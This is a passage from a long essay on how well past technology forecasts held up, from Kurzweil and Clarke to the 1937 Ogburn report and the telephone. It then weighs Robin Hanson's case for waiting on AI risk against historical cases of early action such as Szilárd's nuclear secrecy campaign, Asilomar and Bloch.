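Dan Luu, a programmer, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions as literally as he could, counting near misses as misses and leaving out anything a writer said "may" happen. Most of the futurists had been too vague, or had looked too far ahead, to be given a percentage. Among the rest, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 8 out of 79 predictions right in part of a 1998 book, and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3 percent right in the first half of a 1997 book. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right on a list that a business associate of his had cited as evidence that he was right 86 percent of the time.

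Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that growth would speed up in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based on two exercises in which volunteers rated predictions from 1999. True and false ratings were about equal for the predictions about 2009, but false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for those about 2019. Luu objected that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so the vote totals do not show what share of the predictions came true. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction about 2019, only 3 out of 105 averaged out to "true". The objection seems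 fair, and it makes Kurzweil's record look worse than Karnofsky suggests.

Luu then looked for people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five or ten years, and got about half of them right. Microsoft executives of the 1990s described the rise of the web in internal memos, including the danger that the browser would become a more important platform than Windows. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes. He admitted that he had picked these people from memory, which favors people already known to have been right. Steve Ballmer also had expertise, but in 2007, while running Microsoft, he said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

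The economist Bryan Caplan has the perfect score in Luu's collection, and reports winning 23 bets out of 23. He mostly bets against other people's drastic claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain did not leave until 31 January 2020. A forecaster who works this way can keep an excellent score until an upheaval comes, so the score is not much use to people preparing for one.

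### Disputed marks

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly over how to read single words. Around 1949 Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong because Heinlein was imagining a couple whose elderly aunt had retired to the Moon, and Arb took him to mean travel for ordinary people. The context favours that reading, but someone who saw only the sentence would have marked it correct, since the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957 and its first cosmonaut in 1961.

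In the same piece, Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's researchers marked this right, apparently with autopilots in mind. A reader pointed out that no central computer flies the world's aircraft. Arb, which had offered to pay for corrections, changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction had plainly failed. Critics also disagree about Heinlein's predictions as a whole. Justin Rye found them laughably inaccurate in 1997, while Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, calls them "both bold and accurate".

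Clarke wrote in 1960 that surgeons would certainly be able to operate "a world away from their patients" one day, and that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. He gave no date, so Arb assumed 1997 and marked him wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy". In September 2001, about four years after Arb's assumed date, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke was right that such an operation would be possible, but he was wrong that hospitals would do it routinely, and they still do not.

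A forecast's score also depends on when it is marked. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke said that engineers were working on computers that could program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb marked this as wrong in 2022. It gave him a near miss for saying that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Someone marking the book in 2026 would probably say Clarke had the right idea but was a few years early.

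Hiring people to make such judgements is slow, and the Big Three study took about eight weeks of work. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried using language models instead, on a single newspaper article by Asimov. The first model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs. A later model, o1, was steadier and found between 12 and 17. In a typical run o1 found 15, against 14 in the original study. Ten of these matched predictions in the original study, and seven of the ten received the same mark.

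Some of this agreement arose because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's marks closer to the human ones. The agreement also shows only that the model judged like the original markers, whose own judgments were open to dispute. Automated marking would let researchers test hundreds of obscure forecasters instead of a few famous ones, which would reduce selection by outcome. But they would first have to find the texts, which took five of the eight weeks.

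### Vague words and hidden confidence

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Some were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the true figure was about 370). But a group of forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how often a reliable forecast could be wrong. They also expected a central store of data, "with wide access", between 1971 and 1991, which may have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

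Few past forecasters said how confident they were. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came closer than most. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their 1967 list of a hundred innovations, though it is unclear what agreeing with an item meant. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the list's success rate at about 45 percent. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly, and two of their four lowest marks went to human hibernation.

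Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought less likely. They called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". At most, then, they would have bet five to one on an item in the second list, which implies a probability of

5 ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 83 percent.

The forecasters seem to have expected at least 83 of their first hundred predictions to come true, but about 45 did, so they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky rightly replies that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that often come true. But anyone who had spent money relying on these forecasters' confidence would have wasted a lot of it.

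We also don't know whether 45 percent was a good score, because nobody in 1967 asked other well-informed people about the same hundred innovations. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. He could then compare the experts with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on such a question. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, though Muehlhauser notes that it fell less than he had expected from the way people quote the result.

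Recent forecasts about AI are easier to grade because many include dates and probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described very rapid progress. When members of the same team graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that its forecasters had instead underestimated progress. In 2022, its AI experts put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 percent on average, and forecasters with strong records put it at 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that its current experts still seemed to be underestimating progress.

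### Machines and their consequences

These AI forecasts mostly concern what systems can do, which may be easier to predict than their social effects. In *Futurism's Track Record*, a short piece from about 2014, Muehlhauser gave his impressions after reading many old predictions. He thought educated people almost always underestimate what will become technically feasible, and that futurists do much better but expect things too soon. He also thought futurists, like everyone else, have little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which inventions will sell.

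He offered no figures, but the Big Three study provides some. Its markers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives the second:

| Right, leaving out the ambiguous | What technology could do | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
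| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three men did worse on the second group. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the markers had to decide which group each prediction belonged to, but the historian George Wise found the same pattern in a study, published in 1976, of 1,556 predictions that Americans had made between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were in progress, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Wise also found that experts did hardly better than anyone else, which counts against Luu's advice to trust people who know the subject.

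Asimov's failed predictions show one reason for the difference. He expected large solar power stations in the desert and a worldwide campaign for birth control by 2014. Scientific American points out that people could have done such things but lacked the will. A forecaster can understand a technology well and still misjudge how voters, churches and electricity companies will respond to it.

### Who foresaw what the telephone would do?

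Some people have predicted the social effects of technology well, and Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out how. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students collected predictions made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, and compared them with what happened.

Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, made one of the best forecasts. In March 1878, when the first commercial telephone exchange was two months old, he wrote to possible investors in Britain describing a network that would link houses, shops and factories through a central office, so that any two places in a city could talk directly. He expected wires to join the cities too. The next year William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed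 the telephone less than America did, because Britain had plenty of messenger boys.

Preece understood the telephone at least as well as Bell did. Pool credits the successful forecasts to technical knowledge combined with hard thinking about the market. Bell was asking people for money, so he had to work out who would pay for a telephone and what they would use it for. Preece already had a working telegraph service and cheap messenger boys. The railway's traffic takers had reasoned much as Bell did.

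Many of Pool's best forecasters also had the power to make their predictions come true. Theodore Vail, who twice ran Bell's business, predicted a telephone service that reached everyone and spent much of his career building it, so his prediction was partly a plan. Some people with no stake in the company also forecast well. In January 1880 the magazine *Scientific American* predicted "a new organization of society", in which anyone, however isolated, could call anyone else. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that telephones and fast transport would let businessmen work from home and cities spread into the countryside.

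Wells was right that the telephone would help people move out to suburbs, but it also helped to crowd them together in city centres. John J. Carty, an engineer with the Bell company, argued in 1908 that skyscrapers depended on the telephone, because without it messengers would need so many lifts that little room would be left for offices. A city planner who had heard only Wells's prediction would have prepared for suburbs but not for dense districts of skyscrapers like those in Manhattan.

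Forecasts based on what customers will pay for can also be wrong. The sociologist Claude Fischer found in *America Calling* (1992) that telephone companies sold their service mainly for business and household errands, and that into the 1920s many managers regarded friendly chat as a misuse of the line. Customers, especially women and farming families, chatted anyway, and the companies eventually began to advertise this use. The builders of ARPANET later made a similar mistake about electronic mail. In both cases, the people who knew the system best learned how it would be used by watching others use it.

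### Washington's list of 1937

The United States government once tried to prepare for new technology by forecasting it. In 1937 a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report of nearly four hundred pages for President Roosevelt's planning agency. Ogburn had long argued that laws and customs adapt to inventions too slowly, and that the delay does harm. He thought officials could shorten the delay if they knew what was coming.

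He was optimistic because of the diffusion lag, which the report put at an average of about thirty years between an invention's origins and its social effects. It concluded that even an invention as powerful as the printing press gives some warning, so officials could watch existing inventions instead of guessing what inventors might think of next. The report named thirteen that deserved immediate study, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning, prefabricated houses, the mechanical cotton picker and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in tanks of liquid).

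The list was good, though growing crops in tanks has not replaced much field farming. But the report gave no useful warning of nuclear weapons, electronic computers, jet engines or antibiotics, all of which were in use within ten years. These omissions would not lower Ogburn's score in a study like the one of Asimov, because such studies score only written predictions. Nuclear weapons were also an exception to his rule about warning time. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, more than a year after the report came out, and an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later.

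The cotton picker was the committee's best chance to show that a correct forecast could help. The brothers John and Mack Rust had demonstrated their machine in Mississippi in 1936. Ogburn saw that it could put huge numbers of southern field workers out of work. In his report, he asked whether they would move to the cities of the North and West, and whether the government would plan for it in time. He had foreseen the machine's arrival and its main effect, and had suggested that the government look for a remedy.

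Congress abolished the planning agency in 1943. Machines picked almost none of the American cotton crop at the end of the Second World War and nearly all of it by about 1970. Over roughly those years, several million black southerners moved north and west. The mechanical picker was only one cause, since many left for factory jobs or to escape segregation before any machine reached their county. Still, Ogburn had asked the right question thirty years early, and the federal government never made a plan for the workers the machines displaced.

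## People who acted early on a predicted danger, and the case for waiting

Even if the government had taken up Ogburn's question about the cotton picker, an early plan might not have helped much. Planners in 1937 did not know how fast the machine would spread, where the workers would go or what jobs they would find there. The economist Robin Hanson thinks most early preparation has this problem. He advises people who worry about a distant technology to wait until they can see it.

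### Hanson's argument

Hanson has applied this advice mainly to AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued that people will later know more about the problem and have more money to spend on it. Money invested at 4 percent a year grows about sevenfold in fifty years, so spending a million dollars now on a problem fifty years away leaves later researchers with about seven million dollars less. Hanson accepts that AI will deserve a good deal of attention at some point, but he thinks people who want to start now have to show why this case is an exception.

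He also thinks that useful work on a danger usually begins with a concrete design. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. The firm knows what the system is for and can watch it work, so it would soon notice if the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, and would replace it. Nobody would need to have planned for the failure decades in advance.

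In the interview, Hanson imagined giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction and police intrusions on privacy. They would have wasted their time. Training successors would not have helped either, because a field of study is useful only if it is ready around when the problem arises. He also worries that the public will get used to warnings about AI that seem to come to nothing, and will then ignore one that matters.

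A gap of a thousand years makes the argument for waiting look stronger than it is, since nobody proposes to prepare that far ahead. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then, such as the Mathematical Olympiad result of 2025, makes that estimate look too long. If it is only five years away, money invested at 4 percent will have grown by little more than a fifth, and a field that takes ten years to build won't be ready in time. The point about concrete designs depends less on dates and is harder to answer.

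Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, has proposed a thought experiment that shows the same difficulty over a shorter period. Someone in 1750 knows that industrialisation is coming and wants it to go well, but it is very hard to say what he should do. He could not have drafted sensible rules for cotton mills or steam railways, because nobody had built any. He also could not have known whether to worry more about wages, smoke or war, and historians still dispute what happened to wages.

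This person did have at least one good option, which was to oppose slavery. In 1754 John Woolman, a Quaker tailor in New Jersey, published an essay against it. Forty years later British cotton mills were creating an enormous demand for cotton grown by slaves, which made every earlier success against slavery more valuable than Woolman could have known. He didn't need to foresee the mills, because he thought slavery was wrong anyway. The thought experiment is therefore strongest against measures that make sense only if a particular forecast is right.

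### A search for people who acted decades ahead

Hanson's advice rests partly on a claim about history, which we can check by looking for people who prepared decades ahead. If many tried and failed, that is a bad sign for anyone doing the same now. If hardly anyone tried, we can learn much less from the lack of successes.

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked at twenty possible cases, which he and his colleagues found by searching the internet, asking friends and offering a bounty for leads. He spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on several criteria. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead of a severe and new threat, without much support from other scientists, on the basis of a complicated prediction, and with a solution that had little other use. It also scored highly if they had few chances to find out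 whether their solution was working and to correct it.

Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested these criteria in 2015 as features that make work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed. A high score therefore means that people faced difficulties like those of preparing for AI, not that they acted well. Years in advance and lack of feedback together account for about two thirds of the weighting.

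AI Impacts had already studied two cases at length, Leó Szilárd's work on nuclear weapons and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and Korzekwa scored them for comparison. No new case scored higher than Szilárd. AI Impacts counts six of the new ones as promising but describes only these five:

| Case | What people prepared for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Szilárd, for comparison* | Nuclear weapons | 7.24 |
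| Alexander Fleming's warning of 1945 | Bacteria that resist antibiotics | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, a software project | Quantum computers that break today's codes | 6.80 |
| Protection of power grids | Severe solar storms | 6.74 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | 6.14 |
| Search for new bananas and fungicides | A fungus that kills the main export variety | 6.12 |
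| *Asilomar, for comparison* | Dangerous new organisms | 5.70 |

The sixth may be the nuclear plant at Fukushima, which Korzekwa rated worth further study. But he also lists it among cases where disaster could already have struck at any time.

The scores are very rough. More than half of the cases might have outscored Szilárd on a favourable reading, and the top one seems to rest on a mistake. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug would breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts says that he spoke more than twenty years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. In fact researchers in Oxford had described bacteria that destroy penicillin in 1940, and by 1948 most of the staphylococci tested at one London hospital were resistant. The survey gives 9.6 points for a lead of twenty years and 2.75 for no lead at all. If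 it credited Fleming with twenty years, the correction costs him

(9.6 − 2.75) × 20/44 ≈ 3.1 points,

since years in advance has 20 of the 44 units of weight. His score falls to about 4, well below Asilomar's.

Some of the other cases were easy to exclude. Clair Patterson, the geochemist who fought leaded petrol, was trying to stop harm that had already begun. Programmers could fix the year 2000 bug shortly before the date. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), but it never came on the scale he expected.

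Korzekwa found that people nearly always had more feedback than he expected. Before Katrina, planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss army prepared a mountain fortress against an invasion that never came, but it could learn which weapons worked by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that people preparing for advanced AI may also have more chances to learn than they think, or that AI may be unusual. The first reading favours Hanson, because people who can learn from small failures have less need to plan everything in advance.

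### Szilárd's patent

Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany when Hitler took power in 1933 and moved to London. He knew *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which aircraft drop atomic bombs that burn for years. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* treats the novel as a moderately good example of early action, though Wells may also have had other reasons for writing it.

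In London, Szilárd thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. Suppose a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes a nucleus and makes it give off two neutrons. Those two strike other nuclei and produce four, and so on. After eighty rounds there are about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, and that summer he added the idea of a critical mass (the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction) and the possibility of an explosion. He wanted the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office declined, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

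Historians disagree about what Szilárd hoped to achieve with the patent. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), treats it as an attempt to control the use of the idea by the only means open to a scientist at the time. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilárd was trying to get the British military interested enough to pay for research and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Grace also wrote a long study of Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary of it, *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

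In 1935 Szilárd also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected them to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy, and some suspected that he wanted the patent to make money.

They also had a good scientific objection. Nobody knew of any nucleus that behaved as Szilárd's scheme required. The reactions he had in mind would not have worked, and they did not include fission, in which a heavy nucleus breaks into two large pieces. Wellerstein told Grace that physicists in 1934 had some reason to see Szilárd as a crank. Szilárd tested one element after another without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin were finding that neutrons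 split uranium. When the news reached him in January, he cabled the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

So far this fits Hanson's advice well. Szilárd worked on the danger for five years without a concrete design and got almost nothing done. British funding might even have made things worse. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* reports that he was later glad he had not pursued the chain reaction in Britain, because his work might have helped Germany get the bomb first. But those five years of thinking prepared him for January 1939, when he saw at once what fission might mean and already had a plan for keeping it secret.

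### Three months to keep a secret

A chain reaction in uranium would work only if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilárd, who had moved to New York, wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility until they knew whether it did. He proposed this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" By Szilárd's account, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

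On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was also studying fission. He suggested that they might have to stop publishing and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. According to Weart, the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

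Fermi and Szilárd had found the same thing and sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the papers held back, though he still disagreed and said only that he would accept the majority's view. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the number that mattered most, the average number of neutrons per fission.

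Over the next few weeks Szilárd's group nearly succeeded. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and the group expected the main British journals to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who ran the institute in Copenhagen, doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his staff to wait. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States, also joined. Under the plan, authors could still send their papers to journals, which would record who had made a discovery first but delay printing the papers.

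The French refused. They believed in open science, and they needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. They also did not believe that every laboratory would keep the promise. The request had come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. In April they published their estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the subject that month. MIRI says that the French paper led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes.

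At Columbia, the head of the physics department had also decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilárd had told a physicist in Illinois about the results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi found that this physicist already knew the results, he concluded that they were no longer secret.

### What the secrecy achieved

Szilárd tried again in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. This time Fermi reluctantly kept the result to himself. By the middle of that year, American physicists and journals had a fairly complete system for withholding such papers.

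In many accounts, withholding Fermi's paper was the decisive success. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption of neutrons in graphite and got more than twice Fermi's figure. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could get only from one plant in Norway. According to these accounts, impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement, and he would have discovered the error if he had seen Fermi's paper.

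*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) rejects much of this story, based on a new analysis of the German reports. Fermi and Bothe both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither result is reliable as it stands. The Americans could make their graphite from very pure petroleum coke, and Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical for a reactor. If so, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite might work, but they still would not have had any. Secrecy could still have delayed them a little. MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference.

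The letter that Szilárd drafted for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939 is much more famous than his secrecy campaign. It grew out of a plan to warn the Belgians not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo. According to Physics World, it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. But Roosevelt responded only by appointing a small committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945, records that the committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments.

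Wellerstein told Grace that the real push for the American bomb came from Britain. In 1941 British scientists reported that the United States could probably build a bomb, but the chairman of Roosevelt's committee did not pass the report on. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Bush took over the work and pushed it into production in late 1942. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have come at about the same time without Einstein's letter. He considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important act because it got physicists used to having their papers reviewed for security. The government later built on that system.

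Szilárd foresaw the atomic bomb better than almost anyone, and he understood that it could matter in a war with Germany. His remedies were much less successful than his predictions. They addressed the threat of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. In 1945 he petitioned the American government not to use its own bomb on Japan.

### The Asilomar conference

The biologists who met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 had a much more immediate problem. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) traces it to 1972, when Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such bacteria escaped, and Berg decided not to go ahead.

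In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Biologists were excited and alarmed, because almost any laboratory could now do this. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of the experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had to decide whether to end the halt, and on what terms.

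Participants worried about bacteria that might spread cancer, resist drugs or attack plants, but had almost no evidence about how likely any of this was. They agreed to resume most of the work under four levels of precaution and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. They wanted riskier work to use strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and two other eminent biologists voted against the final document. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, soon made similar rules a condition of its grants. Companies also followed the rules voluntarily.

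The feared organisms never appeared. As biologists learned more, they relaxed the rules, and by 2015 little was left of them. Scientists still dispute whether the participants should have known that the danger was small. Grace leaves the question open, and fairly points out that people can take precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely. But the harm was probably never going to occur, so we cannot credit the conference with preventing it.

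It is unclear whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape could destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their makers had thought. Many participants wanted to get back to their experiments and keep government regulators away, so it is uncertain whether they would have stopped for good if the risks had looked worse.

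The conference did have some benefits. Newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes carelessly, and the rules forced them to learn proper laboratory safety, which would have been worth doing anyway. Berg believes that the scientists also won public trust by raising the alarm themselves. Even so, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board mostly of non-scientists.

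Grace looked for signs that the participants were preparing for dangers fifteen years or more away and found hardly any. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on anything more than five years ahead because they were busy with existing experiments. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. This narrow focus caused a lasting problem. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* notes that much of the thinking that came out of Asilomar treated an organism as safe if it stayed inside the laboratory. Such rules are little help with crops or soil bacteria engineered for release.

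Asilomar therefore makes waiting look reasonable, at least on Hanson's terms. Biologists acted once a concrete technique existed, and they set rules less than two years after raising the alarm. But the danger was probably never real, so the case doesn't show that two years would have been soon enough to prevent a real one.

### Bloch and the next European war

Jan Bloch's prediction was as concrete as Hanson could ask for. In 1898 Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made a fortune from railways, published six volumes in Russian on the future of war. Armies already had magazine rifles accurate at long range and smokeless powder, which did not give away the shooter. Bloch concluded from this that soldiers who attacked across open ground would die in huge numbers, so both sides would dig in. "Everybody will be entrenched in the next war," he told the English journalist W. T. Stead. He expected a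 long stalemate in which hunger, debt and revolution would decide the outcome.

Sixteen years later the western front looked much like this. The blockade brought hunger to Germany, and the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies all fell. Bloch was wrong about some things. The armies in the east moved hundreds of miles, and governments borrowed and rationed their way through more than four years of fighting, which he had thought hardly possible. Still, few forecasts of a technology's effects have been as good.

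As a remedy, he wanted governments to settle disputes by arbitration, and he campaigned for this at the peace conference that the Tsar called at The Hague in 1899. His book may have encouraged the Tsar, though Russia also had reason to want a limit on arms because it was having trouble paying for new artillery. The delegates set up a court of arbitration that governments could use if they wished, but they did not limit armies. They also banned shells that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the cylinders from which the Germans released chlorine in 1915.

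The historian Michael Howard argued in the 1980s that the generals had not ignored Bloch and understood modern firepower fairly well. They had watched the Japanese capture Russian trenches in 1904 and 1905 with very heavy casualties, and concluded that determined troops could still win if their commanders accepted the losses. Alfred von Schlieffen, the former head of the German general staff, agreed with Bloch that a modern economy could not stand a long war, but he took this as a reason to plan for a very quick victory rather than a reason not to fight, as Bloch did.

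Waiting for better information would not have helped Bloch, because the rifles were already in service when he wrote. But no government could safely act on his advice unless its rivals did too. Szilárd later faced the same problem on a smaller scale, when nearly all the laboratories agreed but one refused, which undid the agreement.

### Why some preparation cannot wait

The best reply to Hanson is that some choices are open only for a short time. Physicists had about three months in 1939 between the news of fission and the French paper on neutrons. Anybody who had started thinking about secrecy in February would have had to invent a scheme, win over physicists in several countries and deal with the journals before the end of April. Szilárd had his scheme ready and still ran out of time. The chance to settle cheaply on one railway gauge passed in much the same way.

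Such choices are also hard to recognise in advance. Brunel's directors, for example, dismissed Hawkshaw's warning. If physicists had agreed on nuclear secrecy in 1935, the agreement might have held in 1939, but they would have had to make it because of a reaction that nobody had seen and that did not exist in the form Szilárd then imagined.

The possibility of very fast change is another reason to start early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and Hanson's old debating partner, has argued that one AI system might improve so quickly that nobody could influence it afterwards. Hanson told AI Impacts that early work would make sense in that case. If such a system will appear without warning, on average two centuries from now, there is about a half-percent chance that it comes next year, which is high enough to justify doing something today.

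Hanson doubts that AI will arrive this way, because most progress consists of many small improvements. He gives the example of locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI improves like that, people will see problems while the systems are still weak. AI Impacts' search for large jumps partly supports him, since it found only ten clear ones, but nuclear weapons were among them. A smooth change can also be too fast for the people who have to respond. Philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI might compress a century of technological change into a decade. Parliament took almost sixty years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened to make good brakes compulsory, and a legislature that slow would not act until long after the decade had ended.

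In his financial argument, Hanson also treats all preparation as if it were money. Szilárd's most useful preparation was five years of thinking about chain reactions, and he could not have saved up that time to use in January 1939. The thinking also cost little money. This suggests a compromise in which a few people study a distant danger and get to know the people who would have to act, while nearly everyone else waits. Hanson might not object very strongly, since he says in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that he does not mind small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. He objects to so many long-term thinkers working on AI risk.

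### Waiting for something to happen

Most people do wait. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases where scientists or companies had agreed among themselves to limit a dangerous technology, with little help from government. He started with twenty leads, spent an hour or two on each and ended up with six cases. He judged the physicists' secrecy campaign and Asilomar the most successful. In others, biology journals tried to hold back dangerous papers, and companies that make DNA to order tried to screen their customers.

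In the successful cases, an event had made the danger easy to believe in. Physicists came to accept secrecy as Germany went to war. Biologists met at Asilomar after Berg and others had shown what the new methods could do. Journals and DNA companies acted after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Nanotechnology had no comparable event, and its attempt at self-governance failed.

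Loke found that being in a small field seemed to help, because agreement is easier there. Four companies made 80 percent of the synthetic DNA. Support from famous scientists and journals also seemed to help, as did the fear that government would step in. Governments often wrote the rules down afterwards, though not always more strictly. The US health department's guidance on screening DNA orders, for example, was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

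If a visible event usually comes first, people who expect a danger should have proposals ready for the day it becomes believable. Szilárd's plan went nowhere in 1935, but four years later physicists in three countries were willing to try a very similar one. Having proposals ready is also the most plausible way to reconcile Hanson with his critics, because the early work prepares for the moment when a concrete problem appears. But this requires a warning before the disaster, as when fission was discovered more than six years before Hiroshima. A visible event can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered germs probably distracted people from natural ones, which he still considers more promising as weapons.

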